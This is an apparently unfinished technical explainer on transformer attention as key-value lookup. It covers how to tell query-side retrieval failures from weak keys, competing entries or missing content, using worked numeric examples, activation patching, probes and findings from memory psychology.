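# Query-side retrieval failures in attention: how to tell a bad query from a weak key or missing information

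## How attention looks things up

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it can use the text in its input and information stored in its parameters during training. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, works much like a search. At the position where the next token is due, the network forms a vector called a query. It compares the query with vectors called keys, one for each token it has read, and passes on information from the tokens whose keys match best.

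An attention lookup can fail even when the information is present. The right key may match the query poorly, other keys may match better, or the query may specify the wrong thing. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, and the same as when the information is missing, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of the parts of attention.

### Tokens, layers and heads

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, thousands in many later models). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at each position is now usually called the residual stream, and all layers read from it and add to it.

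The attention part of a layer has several parallel heads, each with its own learned weight matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because a single head has to average over everything it attends to, while separate heads can pick up different kinds of information from different places.

Take one head, and call the position that the network is now processing the reading position. Write $x_r$ for the residual stream there and $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the head computes a query, and for each token a key and a value:

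$$q = x_r W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

The value is the content that token $i$ will pass on if it receives attention. The score of token $i$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Without the division, scores would grow with the length of the vectors and push the next step to extremes. That step, the softmax, turns the scores into attention shares that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

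$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A last matrix combines the outputs of all the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at the reading position.

### A lookup with three entries

Suppose the input gives three locker codes, 17 for Ana, 42 for Ben and 80 for Cara, and ends with "Ben's code is". Consider a head with vectors of length four, and ignore every token except the three codes. The first three numbers of each key stand for Ana, Ben and Cara, and the fourth marks the token as a code. The key at "42" can contain information about Ben only if an earlier layer has copied his name into the residual stream at that token. The query is (0, 2, 0, 1), meaning "Ben, code".

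| | 17 (Ana) | 42 (Ben) | 80 (Cara) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (4, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 4, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| Dot product with the query | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Score (divided by √4 = 2) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Attention share | 2% | 96% | 2% |

The output is therefore almost entirely the value vector of "42", with a trace of the other two.

Weakening the query so that its number for Ben drops from 2 to 0.5 changes the scores to 1, 2 and 1 and lowers the right entry's share to 58%. With the query restored, weakening the key of "42" so that its number for Ben drops from 4 to 1 gives the same scores and shares. A score is the product of the query and key vectors, so you can't tell from a low score alone which one is weak. A diagnosis therefore has to change one side while holding the other fixed.

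Because the softmax weights always add up to one, the attention formula has no "not found" result. A head with no good match still returns a weighted average of the values present.

### Finding by resemblance

Ordinary computer memory returns whatever is stored at the address a program supplies. Content-addressable memory is searched by content instead, as Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*. The user supplies a pattern, and the memory compares it with all its stored keys at once and returns the closest match, even if the pattern is incomplete or noisy. Network routers have long used such hardware for fast lookups.

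Attention counts as a content-addressable memory because the score depends on how similar the query and key are, and the formula does not include the key's position. Position can still matter, since transformers also encode token order in the vectors, and a head can learn to match on it. The head matches the query against keys but returns values, so an entry with useful content can be hard to find if its key matches the query poorly.

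Attention closely resembles two models of memory. Sparse distributed memory, which Kanerva developed in 1988 as a model of the brain, writes each pattern to many neighbouring locations and reads by averaging over all the locations near the cue. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) showed that a pattern's weight in this average falls almost exponentially with its distance from the cue. Softmax weights behave in roughly the same way if the vectors have a fixed length and the scaling is right, and they found that GPT-2 meets these conditions well enough. A modern Hopfield network stores patterns as resting states and moves a cue towards the nearest one. According to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), one step of that movement, with suitable scaling, is given by the attention formula.

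The exponential makes the search more selective. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the noise and the signal in what an associative memory returns, for random keys and a query equal to one of them. With 1,000 entries and keys of length 64, by its formulas, the noise is about 16 times the signal if the memory weights values by the bare dot product, and less than a thousandth of the signal if it uses exponential weights. Keys in a real model are far from random, though, and entries that resemble one another interfere much more than this.

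### Keys first, query later

Today's language models mask attention so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so the software computes each token's keys and values once, when the model processes the token, and stores them in the key-value cache.

Every attention head in every layer computes a new query at the reading position, using a residual stream that already includes whatever the lower layers have retrieved.

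A document's keys can't depend on a question that comes after it, so the same keys have to work for any question. If a user pastes in a long contract and then asks about the notice period, the contract's keys don't reflect that question. They could have reflected it if the user had put the question first. Two prompts with the same document followed by different questions therefore have the same keys throughout the document. If one question succeeds and the other fails, a change in those keys can't be the cause, though the keys may still suit one question better than the other.

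### Two stores

The cache holds only the current input, and Zhong and colleagues describe it as a short-term memory that disappears when the run is over. What a model retains from training is in its weights, and much of it appears to be in the feed-forward layers. These, too, have the form of a lookup. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

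where $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from the layer's weight matrices, and $f$ is, in the original design, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) drew out the parallel: each $k_i$ works as a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and each $v_i$ as a value that favours the tokens likely to follow it. The original transformer had 2,048 such entries per layer.

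The idea that keys match patterns and values supply continuations began as a conjecture, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval of knowledge as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer, though the algebra is not in doubt. Unlike attention, the layer has no softmax, so its coefficients need not add up to one, and it can return almost nothing when no key matches. Its keys are also fixed during training rather than computed from the prompt.

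Zhong and colleagues use names to illustrate the division between the cache and the weights. A model has to get the name of a new person in the input from the cache, but it can get a celebrity's name from the weights. Many answers need both stores. Feed-forward layers supply facts about a subject, and attention carries them to the reading position.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists had to distinguish missing memories from unreachable ones long before transformers existed. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on a sheet of blank lines, and the other half did so on a sheet that listed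 the category names.

The category names improved recall on every list, but on the easiest the gain was not significant. On the hardest, with 48 words from 48 categories, students with cues recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16. Both groups had heard the same tape under the same instructions, so the uncued students must also have had the extra words in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. Guessing from the category names does not explain the gap. On the list with the smallest significant difference, the cued students recalled 1.7 more words, while Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing would add 0.16 correct words.

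However, a cue has to fit how the memory was stored. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, had students learn words such as BLACK next to a weakly related word such as "train". In their second experiment, students who got the same weak cues back recalled about 18 of 24 words. When students unexpectedly got strong associates instead, such as "white" for BLACK, they recalled between five and six, no better than a group with no cues. The strong cues did help students who had studied the words alone. According to the encoding specificity principle, a cue is effective only if the person stored the item in relation to it. In the first experiment, strong cues had given some help even after study with weak ones. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues, and they designed the second experiment to prevent that.

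In attention terms, "white" is a sensible query for BLACK in general but a poor match for the key these students had formed. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) applies the same idea to human memory. It proposes that the hippocampus stores keys, which are used to find a memory, and the neocortex stores values, which hold its content. Keys should therefore be easy to tell apart, while values should represent the content accurately. In a small simulation that trained both for the same task, the keys of different classes moved to opposite corners of the space, while the values came to represent the features of each class.

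On this account, people forget mainly because other memories interfere with retrieval, and much less because memories are erased. For example, Gershman and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less likely over time to recall where an item had been, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before. The evidence for retrieval failure is broad, though the assignment of keys and values to particular brain regions is more speculative.

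### The same distinction in language models

Language models show something similar in their behavior. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word. They selected cases in which a model had failed 21 times, then supplied the first letter. In English, this raised the success rate 50 percentage points above that of a plain retry, while a wrong letter lowered it below the plain-retry rate. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the word was "unilateralism", but got it right in all 20 samples when given the letter u. However, a first letter also narrows the candidates, and Xia and colleagues say their controls cannot separate retrieval from a constrained search.

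Researchers use other tools to look inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. A swap, also known as activation patching, replaces one internal vector in a run with the corresponding vector from another run. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its vector to zero.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, used swaps and ablations to test whether encoding specificity applies to attention. They paired factual prompts with counterfactual ones of the same length that call for a different answer. While a model processed the factual prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt, and they stopped the intervention after the first generated token. When they swapped only the keys, the models gave the factual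 answer only about 30 to 40% of the time. When they swapped only the values, the models gave the counterfactual answer in 50 to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and when they swapped both, the models gave it in 100%. The key-only result resembles forgetting, since the values still held the right content but the models mostly failed to produce it.

Dinh and colleagues did not swap queries separately because they considered that swap implied by swapping keys and values together. This is right for a single attention formula, since either swap pairs one prompt's query with the other prompt's keys and values. It is less exact for a whole network, where the residual stream also carries information past the attention heads. The 100% figure also suggests that the paired prompts had nearly interchangeable queries, because a query from the factual prompt worked perfectly well on the counterfactual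 memory. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what keys and values do, but little evidence about bad queries.

Their other experiment used passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word. They set the keys of characteristic words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, to zero in a few heads. In most models this damaged recall more than zeroing the keys of random words, and the difference was stark in OLMo 2, where they ablated every head. A zeroed key has a score of zero but still receives some attention (in the locker example, "42" would keep a share of 16%), so Dinh and colleagues are not quite right to treat it as receiving none. Their interventions changed only what was stored, whereas Thomson and Tulving's experiments with students changed only the cue.

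## What makes a lookup failure the fault of the query

An attention lookup can go wrong in five ways, and only one is the fault of the query. For one head at one reading position, the target is the entry that holds the right answer, and the rivals are the other entries that compete with it for attention.

- Missing content: neither the context nor the weights hold the information, so no query could find it.
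- Weak key: the target is present, but its key matches poorly even with a query that asks for the right thing.
- Poor query: the target's key is fine, but the query specifies something else, or specifies the right thing too faintly.
- Too many rivals: the query and the target's key match as well as they should, but other entries match well enough to take most of the attention.
- Badly passed value: the target gets the attention, but its value vector lacks the answer or the model loses it further on.

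*When Context Changes* (2026) examined prompts that assign a variable one value and later overwrite it, where the model still answered with an old value. For 120 such failures, the researchers built successful counterparts by renaming the earlier assignments so that they no longer competed for the variable in question. In a Qwen model, replacing the old values' keys in the failed runs with those from the successful runs closed 49% of the gap in answer scores. Doing the same with the current value's keys widened the gap by 21%, so the current value's key was not the weak point.

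It is harder to show that a failure arose outside the matching of queries and keys. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied conversations in which models forgot what they had heard in an earlier turn. Forcing more attention onto that turn did not measurably help, while restoring a deep-layer vector repaired most of the failures. The paper concludes that misdirected attention was not the cause. However, it forced attention only in the last layer, and a deep-layer vector already includes the results of many earlier lookups, so a bad match in a lower layer could still be the cause.

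### When a lookup counts as a success

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, count a retrieval as successful if the target's attention share $a_t$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$. By the softmax formula, this condition is equivalent to

$$\gamma = s_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j} \;\geq\; \log \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the retrieval margin. With a single rival, it is the difference between the two scores. A threshold of 0.5 requires a margin of 0, and a threshold of 0.9 requires about 2.2. The margin shrinks if the target's score falls, the rivals' scores rise, or the number of rivals grows.

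No threshold is right for every head, and passing one does not guarantee a correct answer, because the rest of the network still has to use what the lookup returns. Bansal and colleagues adapted Qwen3-4B's query weights to each of a set of bank transaction logs and had the model look for one error in each log. Averaged over all heads, the relevant entries received about the same attention in logs of 512 tokens (0.42) as in logs of 2,536 tokens (0.41), but accuracy fell from 28% to 14%.

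### One attention pattern, two causes

In the locker example, a weak query and a weak key gave the same attention shares. A smaller example, with one rival and no division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, shows how to tell the two faults apart.

| | Query | Target key | Rival key | Scores (target, rival) | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4, 0 | 0.98 |
| Query changed | (0.4, 0.6) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 1.6, 2.4 | 0.31 |
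| Target key changed | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 3) | (0, 4) | −0.8, 0 | 0.31 |

Both failed runs have a margin of −0.8, so they have the same attention pattern. If the values are also the same, the head's output is identical, and we can't tell from anything downstream of the head which vector changed.

Raw scores alone are not enough to tell a query fault from a key fault, even though they differ between the two failures here. The good query combined with a target key of (1.6, 0) and a rival key of (2.4, 4) gives scores of 1.6 and 2.4, the same as the query fault in the table.

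Swapping queries or keys between a failed and a successful run can show which one caused the failure. In the run with the changed query, restoring the good query raises the target's share of attention to 0.98, while restoring the good keys does nothing because they never changed. In the run with the changed target key, the results are reversed. This suggests a working definition based on a matched pair, which is a failed and a successful prompt that differ only in the feature under test. The failure is a query-side fault if using the successful run's query fixes it but using its keys does not. It is a key-side fault if using the successful run's keys fixes it but using its query does not. A weak target key and an overly strong rival are both key-side faults, and swapping the target's key and the rivals' keys separately can distinguish them.

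Changing one side alone can also change a real model's answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. On the query side of certain heads, they replaced a "yellow" feature (a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents the colour) with a "red" one. Attention from the colour word to "banana" dropped in heads that respond to a match and rose in heads that respond to a mismatch, and the answer changed from yes to no.

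### When query and key change together

In practice, a failed run may differ from the successful one on both sides. Write $q$ and $k$ for the successful run's query and key, and $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ for the changes that lead to the failed run. Still leaving out the scaling, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \underbrace{\Delta q \cdot k}_{\text{query term}} + \underbrace{q \cdot \Delta k}_{\text{key term}} + \underbrace{\Delta q \cdot \Delta k}_{\text{interaction}}$$

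In their study of training stability, *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) keep only the query and key terms of the change in a logit and drop the interaction between the two changes. That is reasonable for a single training step, which changes both vectors only slightly. A failed and a successful prompt can differ far more, and then the interaction may be as large as the other terms. Anson and Aitchison also point out that a large query amplifies any change in the keys, and vice versa. A large key term can therefore reflect a small change in the key.

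A change in one score must also be compared with the changes in the rivals' scores, because the softmax ignores any amount added to all scores alike. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) works this out for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. If the addition shifts every key by the same vector, the key term and the interaction are the same for every entry and cancel, so only the query term can redirect attention. For a diagnosis, the expansion should therefore be applied to the target's lead over each rival instead of to the target's score alone.

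The size of the query or key part of a score change can be a misleading measure of its effect on attention. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected concepts into models' internal vectors and split the resulting score changes into these two parts. They were of similar size over the full context, but removing the key part changed the attention distribution three to seven times as much as removing the query part. However, the key part includes the interaction between query and key, so some of that difference may be due to both together.

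The interaction is also why blame sometimes can't be divided. The next table uses the earlier two-dimensional example, with the rival key still at (0, 4), and adds two runs in which both the query and the target key have changed. Restoring both vectors always brings the target's share back to 0.98.

| Failed run | Share | With good query restored | With good keys restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (0.4, 0.6), target key (4, 0) | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
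| Query (1, 0), target key (−0.8, 3) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Query (0.4, 0.6), target key (−0.8, 3) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Query (1, 0.5), target key (2, −4) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With the query (0.4, 0.6) and the target key (−0.8, 3), neither swap repairs the lookup, because each change is enough to break it on its own. The query and key terms each reduce the margin by 4.8, and the interaction adds back 4.68. With the query (1, 0.5) and the target key (2, −4), either swap repairs the lookup. The query term, the key term and the interaction each reduce the margin by 2. The lookup would have survived either change alone, so the failure can't be attributed to just the query or just the key.

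*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same pattern with logic gates. If success needs both of two parts (an AND gate), restoring only one in a failed run doesn't repair it, but breaking either one in a successful run makes it fail. If either part is enough (an OR gate), restoring one repairs the failure, but breaking one does no harm. An investigator who only restores parts, or only breaks them, can therefore overlook a part that matters.

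In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) split the total effect of a prompt change into the effect through one component, the effect through everything else, and an interaction between them. Swapping a good component into a failed run measures the component's own effect, while swapping a bad component into a good run measures that effect plus the interaction. They ranked attention heads by each measure. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) when the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, on a task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.15.

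Their components were whole heads, but the algebra is the same for a query and its keys. They also proved an upper bound on the interaction that shrinks with the size of the changes, so closely matched prompts leave less of the failure that can't be attributed to either the query or the keys alone. If the interaction is still large, swapping one part at a time can't reveal it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that a mechanism can fit every one-part measurement and still mispredict what happens when two parts change together. For one query and one set of keys, testing for the interaction takes little compute because there are only four combinations to run.

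### Why the weights cannot settle it

One might hope to skip the reference run and inspect the model's weights for a faulty query matrix. This fails because queries and keys have no fixed coordinates of their own. Take any invertible matrix $M$, multiply the query weights by it, and undo the multiplication in the key weights:

$$q' = qM, \qquad k' = k(M^{-1})^\top, \qquad q' \cdot k' = q M M^{-1} k^\top = q \cdot k$$

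All scores and model outputs stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that lengths and angles among queries or among keys are not properties of the function the model computes.

Consider the run with the changed query, (0.4, 0.6), and choose

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -1.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query becomes (1, 0), the same numbers as the good query in the original example. The target key becomes (1.6, 0) and the rival key (2.4, 4). The failure now looks like a key fault, although only the coordinates have changed. Swapping in the good run's query still identifies the fault correctly. That query is (2.5, −1.5) in the new coordinates, and it gives scores of 4 for the target and 0 for the rival, so the target's share is 0.98, as before.

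The freedom to choose $M$ is somewhat smaller in most current models. Many encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys (RoPE). Yao and colleagues show that $M$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which is still enough to change lengths and angles. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that when several query heads share one set of keys, the compensating change has to work for all of them. It recommends the product of the query and key matrices as a quantity that does describe the head. This product determines the score for any two residual-stream vectors, but it can't be used to tell which of the two was wrong.

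Yao and colleagues concede that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model, but they say anyone who draws a wider conclusion from it should first show that it recurs across training runs. This matters in practice because KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards cached tokens according to the angles between their keys, so two models with identical behaviour could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by how much the score changes, on average over the model's actual queries, when one key replaces the other. This measure does not depend on the coordinates.

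Experiments also show that a query is right or wrong only in relation to the keys. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tested Gemma-9B on prompts about objects in boxes. The model appears to track which object is in which box with a binding ID, an internal tag that the box and its object share. Shifting the tag in the query redirected attention to a different entry, by 2.66 on the paper's measure. Shifting it in the keys of both boxes and objects did so by 2.08. Shifting queries and keys together had almost no effect (−0.12).

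A failure can be blamed on the query only relative to a reference run, which must use the same weights because another model's queries may use different coordinates. The choice of reference also limits which faults can be found. In *When Context Changes*, the successful prompts differ from the failed ones in the names of the earlier assignments, so comparing them is a good way to find competition among keys but a poor way to find a query that was bad from the start. Two prompts that differ only in the question after a shared document can't reveal a weak key in that document.

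### Whether a better query exists

One tempting shortcut is to blame the query whenever some other query would have found the target. A query can rank the target strictly first exactly when the target's key lies outside the convex hull of the rivals' keys, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the key lies inside the hull, the target's score under any query is a weighted average of the rivals' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the key lies outside, a flat boundary separates it from the hull, and a query perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the target's side, gives the target the top score. For example, if the rival keys are at (4, 0) and (0, 4), no query can rank a target key at (2, 2), their midpoint, strictly first.

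Cover studied this problem in 1967, and Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, applied the mathematics to the output layer, where the network chooses the next token. For each token, they first ran a fast search for an input that would make it the top choice, and they used linear programming only when the search found none. Only 13 of 150 language and translation models had tokens that no input could make the top choice, and most of those tokens were rare or garbled. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, derive a corresponding result for attention. A fixed set of keys divides the space of possible queries into regions, one for each key that can score highest, and some keys may have no region.

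Unreachable keys are probably uncommon in attention too, because in high dimensions a point almost always lies outside the convex hull of the others. For random points from a distribution that is the same in all directions, *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) puts this probability near 1 unless the number of points is exponentially large in the dimension. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for points in a ball. Keys in a trained model are not random, and a head's vectors have fewer dimensions than those at the output layer (64 in some of Anson and Aitchison's models, against 256 to 1,024 in those Grivas and colleagues tested). Still, a better query will usually exist, so its existence is weak evidence that the actual query was at fault.

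In the example with the weak target key, (−0.8, 3), the fault lies with the key even though some query could rescue the lookup. Such a query must exist because the only rival is at (0, 4), which leaves the target outside the hull. The most efficient one points along (−0.8, −1), more than 90° away from the original query. It needs a length of about 3.1 to restore the good run's margin of 4, whereas the original query had a length of 1 and the most efficient query in the good run needed only 0.7.

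Whether the target ranks first depends only on the query's direction, but its share of attention also depends on the query's length. If the target's key is at distance $\delta$ from the hull of $n$ rivals, the query needs a length of at least $\gamma/\delta$ to reach a margin of $\gamma$, and $(\gamma + \log n)/\delta$ is always enough. For a share of 0.9 among 10,000 rivals, the minimum length is between $2.2/\delta$ and $11.4/\delta$. When both queries and keys have limited length, *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) shows how to arrange keys so that a suitable query can pick out any one of them. The number of keys this allows grows exponentially with the square of the length limit.

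Repairing a lookup by adjusting the query has the same weakness as evidence that the query was at fault. Bansal and colleagues calculated that the small change to a query that most increases the target's share of attention moves the query towards the target's key and away from the attention-weighted average of all the keys. This change is zero only if the target's key equals that average, which can happen only inside the hull. Some adjustment to the query will therefore help for nearly any target, even if a damaged key caused the failure.

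It is better to ask whether the model could have formed a query that would have worked. The network usually normalises the residual stream before computing the query from it, which limits the query's length. The query also has to result from reading some actual text. Grivas and colleagues applied a similar limit in their linear programming step, restricting each input number to between −100 and 100 because real activations don't grow without bound. The most direct evidence that the model could have formed such a query is a matched successful run, in which it did.

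### Queries built from earlier lookups

Even a clean swap result locates the fault only relative to one head. In the locker example, the prompt ends with "Ben's code is", and the head forms its query at "is". That word contains nothing about Ben, so an earlier head has to copy the name there. If the earlier head attends to the wrong word because the key at "Ben" is weak, the residual stream at "is" lacks the name and the later head forms a poor query. Swapping in a good query at the later head repairs the answer and correctly identifies a query-side fault in that head, even though the failure began as a key-side fault in the earlier one.

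Keys depend on earlier lookups in the same way. Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" rely partly on a feature at that token which marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads help create this feature by matching a query for titles at "Sally" with the key at the first "Aunt", then carrying information from "Aunt" to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the later heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. If a poor query had made the earlier heads fail, the later heads would have had a weak key.

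Tracing a bad query back through earlier lookups must end at the first layer, where queries and keys depend only on the tokens and their positions, so a chain of lookups can be no longer than the number of layers. But several heads contribute to each query, and others can take over when one fails. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads to change the "Sally" completion, and on fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate. A diagnosis therefore has to name the heads and layers it applies to, because a bad query in one layer can result from a different kind of failure in an earlier layer.

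## Ruling out missing content and competition from other entries

The tests for missing content and competition from other entries come first because they are easier than testing for a bad query. Most involve changing the prompt and asking again.

### Was the text in the input?

The text a user typed or uploaded often differs from the text the model processed. Some software cuts long inputs to a fixed length, for example by removing the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared this with cuts that kept the text needed for the answer, using three Claude models and GPT-5.5. Removing the middle deleted the answer in the vast majority of samples, and accuracy dropped sharply in all eight comparisons. Cuts of the same size that kept the answer did not reduce accuracy.

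Agents that work on long tasks usually shorten their history by summarising it, which is called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens and that two runs may keep different information. Afterwards, the model receives only the shortened version (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Exact numbers and exceptions tend to be lost first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that still lists a cancer drug as effective against several enzymes but omits the figures for how effective it is against each.

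Other systems keep notes in an external store and pass the model only those that seem relevant. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), the user had said that Amara writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The lookup failed outside the model. The notes it returned mentioned only "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the right answer was no.

Cache eviction is harder to notice because the prompt log still shows the full text. To save memory, the serving software deletes some tokens' keys and values, and later tokens can no longer attend to them. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) found that eviction that kept a quarter of the cache caused failures in about 6% of cases when the software chose what to delete after seeing the question. Deleting tokens before the question arrived broke 40 to 58% of answerable examples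 on the same tasks. Each key-value head can evict different tokens, so a token is completely lost only if every head drops it (*Random Attention*, 2026). A fact can therefore survive in some heads but be missing from the head that has to retrieve it.

Checking for missing content means saving the exact token sequence the model received, searching it for the answer, and rerunning the prompt with the full cache if the software evicts cache entries. The search should also cover the text that links the answer to the question, since in the locker example "42" is useless without "Ben". If the text gives two codes for Ben and doesn't show which is current, the information needed to choose between them is missing, however well attention works.

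Deleting the evidence is also a useful check. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, replaced the value in the prompt with a "redacted" marker and left everything else unchanged, to measure how often a model would give the right answer without it. If the model still answers correctly, the prompt is a poor choice for a reference run, because the model may not have looked anything up.

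### Is the answer readable inside the model?

A researcher with access to a model's internal vectors can use a probe to test whether the information is still there during the failed run. For the locker example, the researcher would run the model on many prompts with different names and codes, record the residual stream at one position and layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the right name or code from it. The test prompts must be new and should include some that the model gets wrong.

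A probe for "Ben" at the token "42" tests whether the name reached the position where the key is formed, while a probe for "42" at the final "is" tests whether any lookup has brought the code to the reading position.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models 100 random key-value pairs and asked for one value. Using the vector at the last token, a probe at the best layer could almost perfectly identify which pair held the answer, even when the model answered wrongly. They called this "know but don't tell", though their probe identified the pair's location, not its value. Karim and colleagues probed for the value itself. Their prompts assigned values to two names, with filler after each, and asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value from the list of candidates, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time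 with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512, compared with about 2% by chance.

A high score may say more about the classifier than about the model. A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, or exploit some regularity in the prompts that has nothing to do with the question. Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors with randomly assigned labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's:

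$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

In *When Context Changes*, 2,000 reshuffles of the labels gave accuracies between 3.2% and 6.4%, and a probe for the current value has to beat that range. How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled them only among vectors from the same position, because a probe could otherwise succeed just by detecting the position.

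In lookup tasks, a probe can also beat chance without detecting which value belongs to which key. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that pair six names with six of 25 possible tasks. A probe that detects which six tasks are present, but not which belongs to which name, scores 17%, which is the fair baseline rather than the 4% expected from guessing among all 25.

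Even a selective probe shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. A head that gives the target 2% of its attention still adds the target's value to its output, scaled by 0.02, and a trained classifier may detect this small signal even if later layers ignore it. Comparing the probe with the model on failed prompts alone is also misleading, because the model's accuracy on those prompts is zero by definition.

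Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example in which a probe is always right and the model is often wrong, even though no information is lost. The right answer is 0 or 1, and the internal state contains it exactly. The model's score for answer 0 is always 0, and its score for answer 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, but the right answer can still be recovered from its score for answer 1. The error comes from how the scores compare, not from a retrieval failure. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested Pythia-1.4B for information loss between the final state and the scores. On 193 wrong answers, a probe on the state was right 14% of the time and a probe on the scores 18%. This shows no sign of a loss, but the test was weak because there were only 20 training examples per answer.

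Showing that a vector affects the answer requires changing the vector. In *Legible Failures* (2026), pushing the residual stream towards the right answer repaired 18 to 100% of failures, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size repaired 2 to 18%. Later layers evidently respond to the added direction, but the unmodified model may still have relied on something else.

### Asking again without the rivals

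If the failed prompt contained the evidence, the next step is to run two more versions of it. One contains only the evidence and the question. The other adds neutral text to match the original prompt's length and keep the evidence in its original position.

| Evidence alone | With neutral text | Original | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not competition: the evidence, the question or a later step |
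| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Length or position, possibly with competition as well |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Competition from the other text |

The evidence has to stay in the same position because its position alone can determine whether the model succeeds. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% in a 64,000-token context when the task came at the end and 8% when it came in the middle.

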